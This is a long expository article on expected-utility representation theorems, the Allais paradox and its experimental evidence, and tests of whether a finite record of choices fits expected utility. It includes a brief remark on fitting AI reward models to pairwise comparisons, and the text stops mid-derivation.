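# Expected-utility representation of preferences over gambles, and when checking a few comparisons is enough

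## What are gambles, preferences and representation theorems?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. It gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the best option is the one with the highest sum. Few people have such numbers in mind when they pick an insurance policy or a route to work, but they do prefer some options to others. A representation theorem is a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, ranks options exactly as some expected-utility formula would.

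The axioms concern all of a person's preferences, and in most versions of the theory there are infinitely many. An observer has only a finite record of comparisons, so it matters how many comparisons the observer must examine together before the expected-utility description is justified.

### Acts and lotteries

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk wonders whether to carry an umbrella. A *state* is a full description of how the uncertain facts turn out, and exactly one state is true. Here the two states are that it rains and that it does not. An *outcome* is what the walker ends up with, which here is being wet, dry but carrying the umbrella, or dry without it. An *act* is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state.

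| Act | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered | dry, encumbered |
| Leave it at home | wet | dry, free |

An *event* is a set of states. If the walker distinguished drizzle, showers and downpours instead of treating rain as a single state, "it rains" would be an event containing three states.

The table contains no probabilities because an act does not specify any. A *lottery* is a gamble whose probabilities are part of its description, such as a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry and free. If the walker fully trusts a forecast that gives a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home becomes this lottery. The term "gamble" covers both acts and lotteries.

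For a lottery L that yields the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ).

For an act f, write f(s) for the outcome of f in state s, and P(s) for the decision maker's own probability that s is the true state. Then

EU(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)).

The two sums look alike, but a theorem about lotteries has to derive only utilities from a person's preferences, while a theorem about acts has to derive probabilities too. The formula for acts also assumes that the choice of act does not affect which state is true, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder case, in which a smoker is deciding whether to quit. Her length of life cannot serve as the state, since smoking affects it, so the states would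 have to describe how her body is disposed to react to smoke.

Suppose the walker's utilities are 5 for dry and encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and free, and that her probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

### Existence and uniqueness

A person *weakly prefers* A to B if she finds A at least as good as B. If she also finds B at least as good as A, she is indifferent; otherwise her preference for A is strict. The simplest representation theorem leaves out uncertainty. Suppose there are finitely many options and her preferences are complete (she can compare any two) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). The existence part of the theorem is that each option can then be assigned a number, with higher numbers for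 better options and equal numbers for equally good ones. The uniqueness part specifies which other assignments would work equally well, which here are all those that keep the same order. Mohs' scale of mineral hardness is similar in that topaz has a higher number (8) than talc (1) because topaz scratches talc, but the size of the difference has no meaning.

For gambles a mere ranking is too little. Change the walker's utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, yet taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice flips. A little algebra shows why. The formula favours the umbrella when

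P(rain) × (u(encumbered) − u(wet)) > P(no rain) × (u(free) − u(encumbered)).

With the original utilities, both gaps are 5, so the umbrella is worth carrying if the probability of rain is above one half. With the new utilities, the gaps are 2 and 4, so the probability must be above two thirds. At the walker's probability of 0.6, the umbrella is worth carrying under the original utilities but not under the new ones.

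A theorem about gambles has to yield an *interval scale*, on which the numbers are fixed once we choose a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, preserves the ratios of the differences between utilities, so it never changes which gamble has the higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives such a scale from preferences over lotteries. Savage's theorem derives both the scale and a unique probability for every event from preferences over acts.

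The walker's probabilities are unique and her utilities form an interval scale only when at least two states affect her preferences. *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2003) proves a theorem for acts over finitely many states and describes the exceptions. If she is so sure of rain that what she would get in dry weather never affects her preferences, her choices reveal only a ranking of the outcomes. If she is indifferent between all acts, every assignment of probabilities fits her preferences.

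*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) traces utility and probability to separate lines of work. Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, identified a person's probability for an event with the rate at which she would bet on it, using money in place of utility. They showed that her bets are safe from a guaranteed loss exactly when her rates obey the laws of (finitely additive) probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their book on game theory (1944; second edition 1947), took probabilities as given and derived utility. Leonard Savage then derived both together in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). This history slightly oversimplifies Ramsey's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had already proposed axioms that lead to more or less Savage's result, though he never gave a full proof.

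### Three kinds of axiom

Axioms differ in how much evidence it takes to show that someone violates them. Three comparisons can show a violation of transitivity. For example, a walker violates it if they prefer taking an umbrella to leaving it behind, leaving it behind to wearing a raincoat, and wearing a raincoat to taking the umbrella.

Only two comparisons are needed to show a violation of the sure-thing principle, an axiom for acts. Under this principle, states in which two acts give the same outcome do not affect which act a person prefers. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with bets that pay $100 on a race between horses A, B and C. Suppose a bettor prefers a bet on A to a bet on B, but prefers a bet that pays if B or C wins to a bet that pays if A or C wins. Both bets in the second choice pay $100 if C wins, so the principle requires the bettor to choose between them as if choosing between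 A and B. The bettor violates it by favoring A in the first choice and B in the second.

The continuity axiom for lotteries requires that if one outcome is worst, one in the middle and one best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. The walker breaks this axiom if she would rather be dry and encumbered for certain than accept any chance of getting wet, however small. But no finite number of refusals can show that she breaks it. If she refuses a one-in-ten chance of getting wet, then one in a thousand, then one in a million, she might still accept a smaller chance. The related Archimedean axioms, which rule out that one thing is infinitely better than another, are similarly hard to test. Narens argues in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms* (1974, online 2022) that nobody can verify them empirically except in the most trivial cases.

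It is tempting to conclude that continuity is a harmless technicality. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, has an example against this. It works for any options with three components, and one can read the components as the outcomes of an act in three states. A scientist records someone's preferences among all 27 acts that give −1, 0 or 1 in each state. Among the findings are these:

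- (−1, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, −1, 0);
- (1, −1, 0) is exactly as good as (−1, 1, 0);
- (1, 0, 0) is strictly better than (0, 1, 0).

The record contains no breach of completeness, of transitivity or of independence between the states. Nor does it reveal a breach of continuity, since one can construct continuous preferences that agree with every entry. By a theorem that goes back to Gérard Debreu, however, preferences with all four properties are additive when the outcomes form a continuum and at least three states matter: each state contributes a number that depends on the outcome there, and the act with the higher sum is better. Write W₁ and W₂ for the contributions of the first two states. The two indifferences then require

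W₁(−1) + W₂(0) = W₁(0) + W₂(−1),

W₁(1) + W₂(−1) = W₁(−1) + W₂(1).

Adding the equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves W₁(1) + W₂(0) = W₁(0) + W₂(1). So (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would have to be equally good, but the scientist has observed that they are not. This rules out an additive representation, and therefore also expected utility, which is the special case in which each contribution is a probability times a common utility. The finite record contradicts the four axioms taken together, although it doesn't contradict any one of them alone.

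Continuity has this unexpected force because it implies that certain options exist. When outcomes vary without gaps, as sums of money roughly do, it guarantees an intermediate outcome whenever one is needed to make two acts exactly equally preferred. This makes it close to a *richness condition*, an axiom which requires that enough options exist. Köbberling and Wakker group continuity and richness together as "technical" axioms, as opposed to "intuitive" ones such as transitivity. When considering evidence, it is better to separate the two, because a person's preferences can violate continuity, while a lack of options is not a defect in her preferences.

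The standard theorems need very many options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's set of lotteries must contain every mixture of any two of its members. Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, and he needs events of arbitrarily small probability. The umbrella problem has far fewer options. Its two states and three outcomes allow nine acts, and nobody could offer the walker one of them, which leaves her wet if it doesn't rain and dry if it does. Events of small probability are easier to supply, by adding a long series of coin tosses to the description of each state.

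With finitely many options, the necessary and sufficient conditions for an additive representation are known, but Wakker points out that they form an infinite sequence of axioms, with no straightforward way to test them. Theorists accept the demands of richness because it lets a few simple axioms replace that sequence.

### Counting comparisons

A record is *k-fold consistent* if every set of k of its comparisons fits some expected-utility function. For comparisons of events by likelihood, the definition is the same, with a probability in place of the expected-utility function. *Pairwise consistency* is the case k = 2. The check is weak because the function may differ from one set of k comparisons to the next. The bettor at the horse race fails at k = 2. The walker with the raincoat passes at k = 2, since any two of her three preferences fit some assignment of utilities, but fails at k =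 3. Whether passing at some fixed k guarantees that one function fits the entire record depends on how rich the set of options is.

"Local" can describe a check with a small k, but it can also describe a property that holds in a small region of the options. A check can be local in one sense without being local in the other. Take a pessimist who bets money on the weather. She gives rain a weight of 0.7 when it is the worse state for her and 0.5 when it is the better state. Among bets that pay more in dry weather, she maximises expected utility with rain at 0.7, so even a thousand comparisons confined to those bets would be consistent with expected utility. Among bets that pay more if it rains, she maximises expected utility with rain at 0.5. No single probability fits both regions. Her preferences are an instance of Choquet expected utility, a generalisation in which, as Köbberling and Wakker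 observe, expected utility holds within each set of acts that rank the states in the same order. *Local representability* requires every option to have a region around it in which expected utility holds. The pessimist's preferences satisfy this at any bet with unequal payoffs, but not at the sure amounts, where her two regions meet.

"Pairwise data" means something different, namely that every entry in the record is a choice between two options. It does not specify how many entries an analyst has to examine together. The raincoat cycle consists of pairwise data and is pairwise consistent, but no utility function fits it.

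Developers of AI systems collect many pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. They fit a *reward model* to these choices, which is a function that gives each output a single score. They commonly assume that the log-odds of choosing one output over another equal the difference between their scores (the Bradley-Terry model). They then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. Giving each output one score assumes that a representation exists, but the recorded choices may contain cycles that no scores can reproduce. Scale is again a problem, because a system's outputs vary from run to run and training raises their average score, which is an expected value. An average depends on the gaps between scores, just as the walker's decision depended on whether her utilities were 5, 0 and 10 or 4, 2 and 8,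 but a single choice between two outputs shows only which one the person ranked higher.

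## How do preferences over lotteries yield a utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the utility of each outcome as a probability. They compared getting the outcome for certain with a gamble that gives either the best outcome or the worst. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome at which a person finds the two options equally good.

### The four axioms

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the person compares all lotteries over them. An outcome counts as the lottery that yields it for certain. P ≽ Q means she finds P at least as good as Q, P ≻ Q means she strictly prefers P, and P ~ Q means she is indifferent. For a number α between 0 and 1, the *mixture* αP + (1 − α)R gives each outcome α times its probability in P plus 1 − α times its probability in R. For example, suppose the chance of rain is 60% and the walker tosses a fair coin, taking the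 umbrella on heads and leaving it at home on tails. This mixture leaves her dry and encumbered with probability 50%, wet with 30%, and dry and free with 20%. A lottery is defined by its overall probabilities, so any two procedures that share them are the same lottery.

Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, give a standard version of the axioms. With the order axiom split in two, they are as follows, for all lotteries P, Q and R:

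- **Completeness:** P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P.
- **Transitivity:** if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- **Independence:** for every α strictly between 0 and 1, P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R.
- **Continuity:** if P ≻ Q ≻ R, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αP + (1 − α)R ≻ Q ≻ βP + (1 − β)R.

Continuity means that if P is preferred to Q and Q to R, then P with a small enough chance of R instead is still preferred to Q, and Q is still preferred to R with a small enough chance of P instead.

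The theorem is that her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries P and Q, P ≽ Q exactly when EU(P) ≥ EU(Q).

Two comparisons can expose a violation of independence, one between P and Q and one between their mixtures with R. Exposing a violation of transitivity takes three, as in the raincoat cycle. A single comparison can expose a violation of completeness, provided the person may answer that she cannot rank the two options. If she has to pick one, the record won't show that she cannot rank them. No finite record can expose a violation of continuity.

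### Building the utility

With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If b ~ w, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes and, by independence, between all lotteries, so any constant utility function represents her preferences. If b ≻ w, let M(α) be the lottery that yields b with probability α and w otherwise.

Independence implies that a higher chance of b is always better. Since b ≻ w, mixing each of them with w shows that M(α) ≻ w whenever α > 0. For any smaller chance β, the lottery M(β) is a mixture of M(α) and w, with weights β/α and 1 − β/α. Replacing the w in that mixture with M(α) gives M(α) itself. Since M(α) ≻ w, independence implies that this replacement is an improvement, so M(α) ≻ M(β).

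Next, we find for each outcome x a lottery M(α) that is exactly as good. If x is as good as b or as w, then α is 1 or 0 respectively. Otherwise, as α rises from 0 to 1, M(α) starts out worse than x and ends up better. Because a higher α is always better, there is a single cut-off, α\*, below which M(α) is worse than x and above which it is better. If M(α\*) were better than x, then M(α\*) ≻ x ≻ w, and by continuity some mixture of M(α\*) with a little w would still be better than x. But that mixture has a chance of b below the cut-off, so it must be worse than x, a contradiction. If M(α\*) were worse than x, the same argument with b in place of w would produce a lottery above the cut-off that is still worse than x, which is also impossible. By completeness, M(α\*) ~ x, and we set u(x) = α\*.

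The walker's utilities of 10, 5 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0 on this scale, so being dry and encumbered is as good for her as a gamble with a 50% chance of being dry and free and a 50% chance of getting wet.

It remains to value lotteries. Let P yield the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. By independence, replacing x₁ with M(u(x₁)) leaves the lottery exactly as good as before. The same goes for x₂ and the rest, and transitivity joins these indifferences into one. When every outcome has had its turn, only b and w are left, and the probability of b is

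p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ) = EU(P).

So P ~ M(EU(P)). Since a higher chance of b is better, P ≽ Q exactly when EU(P) ≥ EU(Q), which proves the theorem. In the walker's coin toss, we can replace the 50% chance of being encumbered with a 25% chance of being dry and free and a 25% chance of getting wet. Adding the original 20% gives a 45% chance of being dry and free. Taking the umbrella is equivalent to a 50% chance, so she should take it rather than toss the coin.

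Uniqueness takes one more line. Suppose the expected value of another function v also represents her preferences. Because x ~ M(u(x)), both must have the same expected value under v:

v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))·u(x).

So v equals u times the positive constant v(b) − v(w), plus the constant v(w), which makes utility an interval scale. The walker's other utilities (8 for free, 4 for encumbered and 2 for wet) become 1, 1/3 and 0 on the best-worst scale, so they describe different preferences.

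The theorem also holds when the set of outcomes is infinite, as long as each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. There may then be no best outcome, as with sums of money, but any two outcomes b ≻ w can fix the scale, with u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. If x is better than b, some lottery that gives x with probability α and w otherwise is exactly as good as b, and u(x) = 1/α.

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference. However, the continuity axiom printed in the paper also applies when Q is exactly as good as P, which makes it contradict independence unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries.

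### What continuity excludes

A second walker cares about staying dry above everything else. She picks whichever lottery has the lower chance of getting wet, however small the difference, and considers the chance of walking unencumbered only to break ties. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree.

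Her preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks both differences between them by the same factor and so preserves their order. But they violate continuity. She ranks free above encumbered and encumbered above wet, yet any lottery between free and wet that carries some risk of wet is worse for her than being encumbered for certain. No α can therefore serve as u(encumbered), since M(1) is better than being encumbered and M(α) is worse for every α below 1.

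An observer could never tell this from a finite record of her comparisons. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference in the chance of getting wet between the two lotteries in any recorded pair. Assign the utilities 1 to free, 0 to encumbered and −K to wet, where K is larger than 1/d. In any pair that differs in the chance of getting wet, the drier lottery's lower chance raises its relative expected utility by at least K·d, which is more than 1, while the difference in the chance of being free can lower it by at most 1. In the remaining pairs, only the chance of being free matters. Expected utility therefore reproduces every choice in the record. A new comparison with a smaller d may require a larger K, but some K works for any finite record.

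So, unlike the record in Wakker's three-state example, a finite record of this walker's choices never contradicts the axioms, even in combination.

### How little independence is needed

Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a version of the theorem in 1953 with a stronger continuity axiom and a much weaker independence axiom. They worked with *mixture sets*, which are collections of options with a mixing operation that obeys the usual arithmetic of proportions. The options need not be lotteries. As Qin and Shubik (2015) restate them, the axioms are:

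1. The preferences are complete and transitive.
2. For any x, y and z, the set of proportions α for which αx + (1 − α)y ≽ z is closed, and so is the set for which z ≽ αx + (1 − α)y.
3. If x ~ z, then for any y, ½x + ½y ~ ½z + ½y.

"Closed" means the set contains its limits. If mixtures that put weight 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on on x are all at least as good as z, then so is the mixture that puts weight 0.5 on x.

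Axiom 3 covers only indifference and even mixtures, but applying it repeatedly gives other proportions. If x ~ z, then ½x + ½y ~ ½z + ½y, and mixing both sides evenly with y gives ¼x + ¾y ~ ¼z + ¾y. For the opposite proportions, ¾x + ¼y is an even mixture of x and ½x + ½y. Axiom 3 lets us replace the first component, x, with z, and then the second, ½x + ½y, with ½z + ½y, which gives ¾z + ¼y. Further halving gives every fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and closedness extends the result to the proportions in between. From these three axioms, Herstein and Milnor derived a utility that is linear in mixtures, and therefore the full independence condition, including for strict preferences.

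How much continuity one needs depends on how much independence one assumes. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) notes that under full independence, either von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of continuity or Herstein and Milnor's yields the expected-utility form. Herstein and Milnor's weaker third axiom makes their assumptions harder to test. They gave up most of independence, which two comparisons can refute, and relied more heavily on continuity, which no finite record of comparisons can refute. In *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) describe both versions of continuity as "empirically non-falsifiable in principle". They also prove that the two together rule out preferences that are transitive but incomplete, so a person who cannot rank some pairs of options is in conflict with an assumption that seemed to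 concern only small changes in probability.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that put independence under strain. They are easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
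| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. Many of them also prefer D to C, because D's prize is five times as large and its 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than C's 11%.

No utility function allows both. If A ≻ B, then

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

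If D ≻ C, then

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) leaves

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100),

which is the exact opposite. Independence is the axiom at fault. Let Q be the lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A and B are mixtures of 100 for certain and of Q with the same third lottery, which is 100 for certain. C and D are mixtures of the same two with a sure zero. In each mixture the weight on the third lottery is 0.89, so independence requires A ≻ B and C ≻ D to stand or fall together.

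Each choice alone fits some utility function, so the choices are inconsistent only as a pair. They do not directly violate Herstein and Milnor's third axiom, since neither involves an even mixture of indifferent options. But the axioms together imply expected utility, so a person with Allais's preferences must violate at least one of them.

### How often people make these choices

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled the data of 81 experiments from 29 studies and reanalysed the choices themselves instead of averaging published statistics. An earlier manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues lists the results of each of 83 experiments, with 9,152 pairs of choices in total. The share of people whose two choices contradicted expected utility ranged from 5% to 74%. This range is hard to interpret on its own, because people who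 answered by tossing coins would contradict expected utility half the time. But they would choose B and C as often as A and D, so the researchers compared how often people made each of these pairs of choices.

When the prizes were hypothetical, people chose A and D about three times as often as B and C. With real money, they chose B and C slightly more often. Real prizes are also much smaller, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of paying people. In a representative Dutch sample that Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller studied, 34% chose A and D when the top prize was hypothetical and worth several million dollars, against 19% when it was real and worth about $28. Other designs reverse the effect. In one experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, with different probabilities and a top prize worth $23, 56% chose B and C and 3% chose A and D.

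When John Conlisk gave participants Allais's lotteries as plain lists of probabilities in his 1989 experiments, 44% chose A and D and 7% chose B and C. When he presented lotteries with the same prizes and overall probabilities as draws in several stages, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, the two versions are the same lotteries. At least part of the Allais effect therefore depends on how people read a description, which the formal theory leaves out.

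In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) regrouped the 81 experiments by their probabilities. In the 34 that used Allais's probabilities, the share of participants choosing A and D was on average 17.4 percentage points higher than the share choosing B and C. In the other 47, the share choosing A and D was about 3 points lower than the share choosing B and C.

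Even a clear lead can be misleading if people make errors. Someone who truly prefers A to B and C to D may sometimes pick the wrong option. If she finds C and D harder to tell apart, she will make more mistakes there and choose A with D more often than B with C, even though her preferences fit expected utility. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked 2,102 people online how large the top prize would have to be to make a risky lottery exactly as good as a safer one. If errors in these valuations average out to zero, comparing them gives an unbiased result. Across 20 combinations of probabilities, they found Allais's pattern near his own numbers, but it faded and then reversed as the chance of winning the top prize fell. People also tended to like a mixture of a sure sum and a risky lottery more than either one alone. Expected utility rules this out, since the value of a mixture lies between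 the values of its parts. So independence fails in these data even where Allais's pattern does not appear.

Researchers also disagree about Allais's other example, the *common ratio effect*. In its best-known version, people take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pattern also violates independence, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, collected valuations from 900 people and found no systematic preference of this kind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that valuation tests are biased under standard assumptions about expected utility.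 Using a stricter test based on choices, they find that the effect remains very common in existing data. Both sides need assumptions about how errors arise, so one contradictory pair of choices is weak evidence about one person's preferences.

### Is it a mistake to choose A and D?

Apart from arguments that violators can be led into a series of losing trades, the main defence of independence relies on the tickets. If one of the tickets from 12 to 100 comes up, the person receives the same prize whichever option she chose, so those tickets give her no reason to favour either. Only tickets 1 to 11 can matter, and on those A is identical to C and B to D, so someone who switches has let her choice depend on prizes it cannot affect.

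Allais replied that the parts of a lottery can complement one another, so one cannot value them separately and add up the results. Ticket 1 pays nothing under either B or D, but under B she has given up a certain fortune, whereas under D she would probably have won nothing anyway. Blavatskyy and colleagues explain that Allais set a sure gain against a risky one, with sums that were huge relative to the player's wealth, because he expected complementarity to be strongest there.

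A defender of independence can accept the psychology and keep the axiom by treating "nothing, after giving up a certain fortune" as a different outcome from "nothing", with its own, lower utility. The contradiction then disappears. This fairly describes what some people care about, but it is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which needs preferences over all mixtures of all outcomes. These would include odd lotteries, such as one in which she is certain to win nothing after giving up a certain fortune, or one that mixes a sure 100 million with a chance of having turned it down. Also, if any feeling about the alternatives may count as part of an outcome, no pair of choices could violate independence.

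## How many recorded choices must be checked together?

Suppose an observer records the two Allais choices, A over B and D over C, and checks them against each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in turn. The choices violate none of them. Independence would link the two choices through a third, between a sure 100 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million, but the person never made that choice. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, point out that a computer program checking the axioms would pass such a record, although no utility function fits both choices. Testing a finite record therefore requires searching directly for a utility function that fits the choices.

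### Choices as inequalities

Take a record of m strict choices between lotteries over n outcomes. In choice i, the person picked Pᵢ and rejected Qᵢ. A utility function u fits the record if EU(Pᵢ) > EU(Qᵢ) for every i. Written out, this is

(Pᵢ(o₁) − Qᵢ(o₁))·u(o₁) + … + (Pᵢ(oₙ) − Qᵢ(oₙ))·u(oₙ) > 0.

The observer knows the probabilities but not the utilities, so each choice gives a linear inequality in n unknowns. The inequalities need to be strict because if choosing P over Q meant only that P is at least as good as Q, a constant utility function would fit any record.

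Now let x, y and z be dinners of fish, pasta and steak, and suppose someone makes three choices:

- ½x + ½z over y;
- y over ½x + ½y;
- y over ½y + ½z.

She would rather have pasta than toss a coin between pasta and fish, or between pasta and steak, but she likes a coin toss between fish and steak better than pasta. After simplifying, the inequalities are

u(x) + u(z) > 2u(y), u(y) > u(x), u(y) > u(z).

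Pasta beats both fish and steak, so 2u(y) > u(x) + u(z), which contradicts the choice of the fish-or-steak toss. No utility function fits. Yet any two of the choices are compatible:

| Choices kept | u(x) | u(y) | u(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x + ½z over y; y over ½x + ½y | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ½x + ½z over y; y over ½y + ½z | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| y over ½x + ½y; y over ½y + ½z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The raincoat cycle also passed at k = 2 and failed at k = 3, but the dinner record contains no cycle. It puts ½x + ½z above y, and y above the other two lotteries, which is a valid partial ranking.

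This could not happen with sure options. Border (2020), in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, proves that strict choices among finitely many options fit some utility function exactly when they contain no cycle. If the inequalities contradict one another, some positively weighted sum of them cancels to zero. An option that loses in one of these inequalities must then win in another, or its utility would not cancel. The option it beats there must also win somewhere, and since there are only finitely many options, the choices eventually form a cycle. The argument fails for lotteries because a half chance of an outcome in one choice can cancel against a half chance of it in another, without any whole lottery appearing on both sides.

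### The separation test

Peter Fishburn published a test for such records in 1975, in *Separation theorems and expected utilities*. Choose weights λ₁, …, λₘ, none negative, that sum to 1, and use them to average the chosen lotteries and, separately, the rejected ones. Then a utility function fits the record exactly when no weights make the two averages equal, that is, when no weights satisfy

λ₁P₁ + … + λₘPₘ = λ₁Q₁ + … + λₘQₘ.

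For the dinners, a weight of ⅓ on each choice makes the two averages equal. Both give fish with probability 1/6, pasta with 2/3 and steak with 1/6. For the Allais choices, a weight of ½ on each makes the averages equal. Both pay 500 million with probability 5%, 100 million with 50% and nothing with 45%.

One direction of the proof follows from the fact that the expected utility of an average of lotteries is the average of their expected utilities. If u fits every choice, the average of the chosen lotteries has a higher expected utility than the average of the rejected ones, so the two averages cannot be the same lottery.

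For the other direction, suppose no weights make the averages equal. Let Dᵢ = Pᵢ − Qᵢ, a list of n numbers, and think of it as a point in n-dimensional space. The weighted averages of D₁, …, Dₘ form a convex set, and by assumption the origin lies outside it. Because the set is closed and bounded, it has a point c closest to the origin, and c is not zero. The straight line from c to any Dᵢ stays inside the set, so moving a small fraction t of the way along it cannot bring us closer to the origin:

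|c + t(Dᵢ − c)|² ≥ |c|².

Expanding the square and dividing by t gives 2c·(Dᵢ − c) + t|Dᵢ − c|² ≥ 0. As t shrinks to zero, this leaves c·Dᵢ ≥ c·c > 0. The inequality c·Dᵢ > 0 is the one for choice i, with the coordinates of c as the utilities, so c is a utility function that fits the whole record.

The proof also constructs the utilities. If the diner had made only the two choices in which she takes the pasta, the differences would be (−½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, −½). The point closest to the origin on the segment between them is the midpoint, (−¼, ½, −¼). Its coordinates are utilities for fish, pasta and steak that fit both choices. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, uses the same closest-point argument for a more general theorem, in which some comparisons may be indifferences, written as equations.

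The weights can also be read as probabilities. Suppose a host draws one of the three dinner choices at random, each with probability ⅓, and serves the diner the lottery she picked in that choice. She strictly prefers her pick in every case, but her overall chances of fish, pasta and steak are the same as if he had always served the lottery she turned down. Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, proves the related result that a person's choices either fit expected utility or are dominated in advance for some prior.

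If all the probabilities in the record are fractions, the weights can be fractions too, by a lemma in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021). Multiplying the weights by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers, so a contradiction is a list of choices, possibly with repeats, whose two sides contain the same outcomes in the same total amounts. This is the lottery version of a cancellation condition.

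### Running it on a computer

A linear program finds the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. It needs weak inequalities, so Lim and Strzalecki add a margin. With bounds on the utilities, to stop the margin from growing just because every utility does, the program is:

maximise t, subject to u·Dᵢ ≥ t for every choice i, and −1 ≤ u(o) ≤ 1 for every outcome o.

If the largest t is positive, the program has found utilities that fit, and if it is zero, no utilities fit. In the dinner record the three differences sum to zero, so adding the three constraints gives 0 ≥ 3t, and t cannot be positive.

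An analyst can also search for the weights directly, with m unknowns and n + 1 equations (one for each outcome, and one to make the weights sum to 1). Whatever the result, the analyst ends up with either a list of utilities or a list of weights, which a reader can verify by hand.

Lim and Strzalecki also rewrite the test as a family of axioms. The simplest requires anyone who picks P₁ over Q₁ to pick P₂ over Q₂ whenever P₂ − Q₂ is a positive multiple of P₁ − Q₁. The Allais choices violate this axiom, since their two differences are equal. The general version applies when one difference is a sum of positive multiples of several others. These axioms are easier to compare with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but checking them on a record of m choices means going through 2ᵐ·m! arrangements, or about 3.7 billion for ten choices. A linear program's running time grows only polynomially with the size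 of the record.

A ranking of twenty lotteries implies 190 comparisons, but *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility* (2021) notes that the program needs only the 19 between neighbours, since adding those inequalities gives the rest. The same method works for acts when the analyst fixes the probabilities. For example, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) assumes three equally likely states and tests expected utility by solving a finite system of inequalities whose unknowns are the utilities of finitely many sums of money.

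### The bound for n outcomes

Lim and Strzalecki prove that with n outcomes, checking every group of n choices together is enough. They use Helly's theorem: if every D + 1 sets in a finite family of more than D convex sets in D-dimensional space share a point, then all the sets share a point. Each choice allows a convex set of utility functions, and fixing the sum of the utilities at zero leaves n − 1 dimensions, so D + 1 = n.

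One can also derive the bound from the separation test, with the argument behind Carathéodory's theorem. Suppose a record is contradictory, so that

λ₁D₁ + … + λₖDₖ = 0,

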